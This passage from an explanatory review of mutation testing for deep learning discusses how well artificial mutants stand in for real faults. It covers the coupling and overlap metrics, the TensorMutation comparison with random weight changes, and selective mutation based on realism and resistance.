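This is stronger evidence about unseen faults than most hardware experiments provide, because the unseen mutant always had a different kind of fault. However, the mutants of adjustable strength were only just too mild for the weakened test set to kill, so a small gain in sensitivity could be enough to kill them. The gaze test set also more than doubled, with about 4,600 new inputs added to 4,000. Adding the same number of ordinary images instead would show how much of the improvement came from the search. The 82% also comes from only 23 mutants on two networks, since the ten searches for each mutant all used the same fault.

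### Mutants and real faults

Riccio and colleagues tested on mutants because they knew of no public collection of reproducible real faults. Mutation testing assumes that tests which expose small artificial faults will also expose real ones. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) warns that the hypotheses behind the method don't transfer easily from ordinary programs to machine learning.

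Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, checked the assumption on 86 real faults, each with a corrected version. They trained the faulty, corrected and mutated versions five times each. For every test input x, they recorded P_m(x), the share of mutant networks that it killed, and P_r(x), the same share for the networks with the real fault. They then calculated

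coupling = Σ min(P_m, P_r) / Σ P_m

overlap = Σ min(P_m, P_r) / Σ max(P_m, P_r)

with each sum running over all test inputs. Coupling is high if inputs that kill the mutant also reveal the real fault. Overlap is high only if the reverse is true as well. Suppose three inputs kill the mutant with probabilities 1, 0.4 and 0, and the real fault with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 1. Coupling is then 1/1.4, or 0.71, but overlap is only 1/2.4, or 0.42, because the mutant gives no hint of the third input.

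For most of DeepCrime's kinds of change, median coupling was between 0.5 and about 0.6, while median overlap was about 0.15 to 0.25. With a coupling of 0.55 and an overlap of 0.20, only about a quarter of the inputs that reveal the real fault would also reveal the mutant. Mutants can therefore help a tester find inputs that reveal a real fault, but they are poor substitutes for the fault.

Retrained mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, counting ties in their favour, and edited networks did for the other 30. Both did worse on faults in the training data, such as duplicates and missing values, than on faults in the training program. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that real faults often combine several mistakes, while DeepCrime makes one change at a time.

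Some coupling would arise even if the mutant had nothing to do with the real fault, because inputs near a decision boundary tend to reveal both. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, provide a comparison that addresses this. They trained a network to predict how a DeepCrime fault would change another network's weights, so that they could apply the change without retraining. They then tested these mutants on 12 real faults in small fully connected classifiers, alongside random changes of the same size:

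| Mutants | Median overlap with the real fault |
|---|---|
| Predicted weight changes | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime, retrained | 0.130 |
| Random weight changes of the same size as the predicted ones | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++, a later version of DeepMutation | 0.058 |

The predicted changes significantly outperformed only DeepMutation++. Random changes came close to DeepCrime, which suggests that much of the overlap depends on how severe a mutant is rather than on what kind of mistake it imitates. A difference in severity limits overlap directly. If a mutant fails on 10 inputs and the real fault on 100, their overlap can't exceed 0.1. Twelve faults are too few to show that the kind of mistake doesn't matter, but the results give little support to the idea that mutations must be realistic to find useful test inputs.

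All of these tests used ordinary inputs from existing datasets, so they don't show how often inputs optimised to kill mutants, like those from DeepMetis, would reveal a real fault.

### Choosing which mutants to make

Retraining is expensive. Making and analysing DeepCrime mutants for one LeNet-5 took more than 123 hours, according to Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*. They and their colleagues tried to reduce the cost by making only those kinds of mutant that tend to be both realistic and hard to kill. They measure realism by overlap, and resistance to killing by

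resistance = (1 − S) · (1 − C)

S is the mutant's average probability of being killed by a test input. C is the average share of all mutants killed by the inputs that kill this one, weighted toward inputs that kill it more reliably. If an average input has a 10% chance of killing a mutant, and the inputs that kill it kill an average of 40% of all mutants, its resistance is (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.4), or 0.54. Mutants killed only by unusual inputs score higher because they lead testers to find inputs that the test set lacks.

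Resistance and realism were largely unrelated. On 62 real faults, about a fifth to a quarter of the mutants were above the median on both, close to the quarter expected by chance. The researchers kept a kind of change, such as a particular range of data removal, only if at least 25% of its mutants were above both medians. On 24 other real faults, this selection reduced the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, and raised the share above both medians from 22.1% to 26.6%.

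Picking mutants at random would have saved as much and left that share at about 22%, so the selection improved it by only four or five percentage points. The selection also cut the number of good mutants nearly in half, from about 1,090 to 580. That may not matter if the remaining ones lead testers to the same inputs. Ahmed and Makedonski didn't test this, for example by building one test set from all the mutants and another from the selected ones, then comparing how many real faults each reveals.
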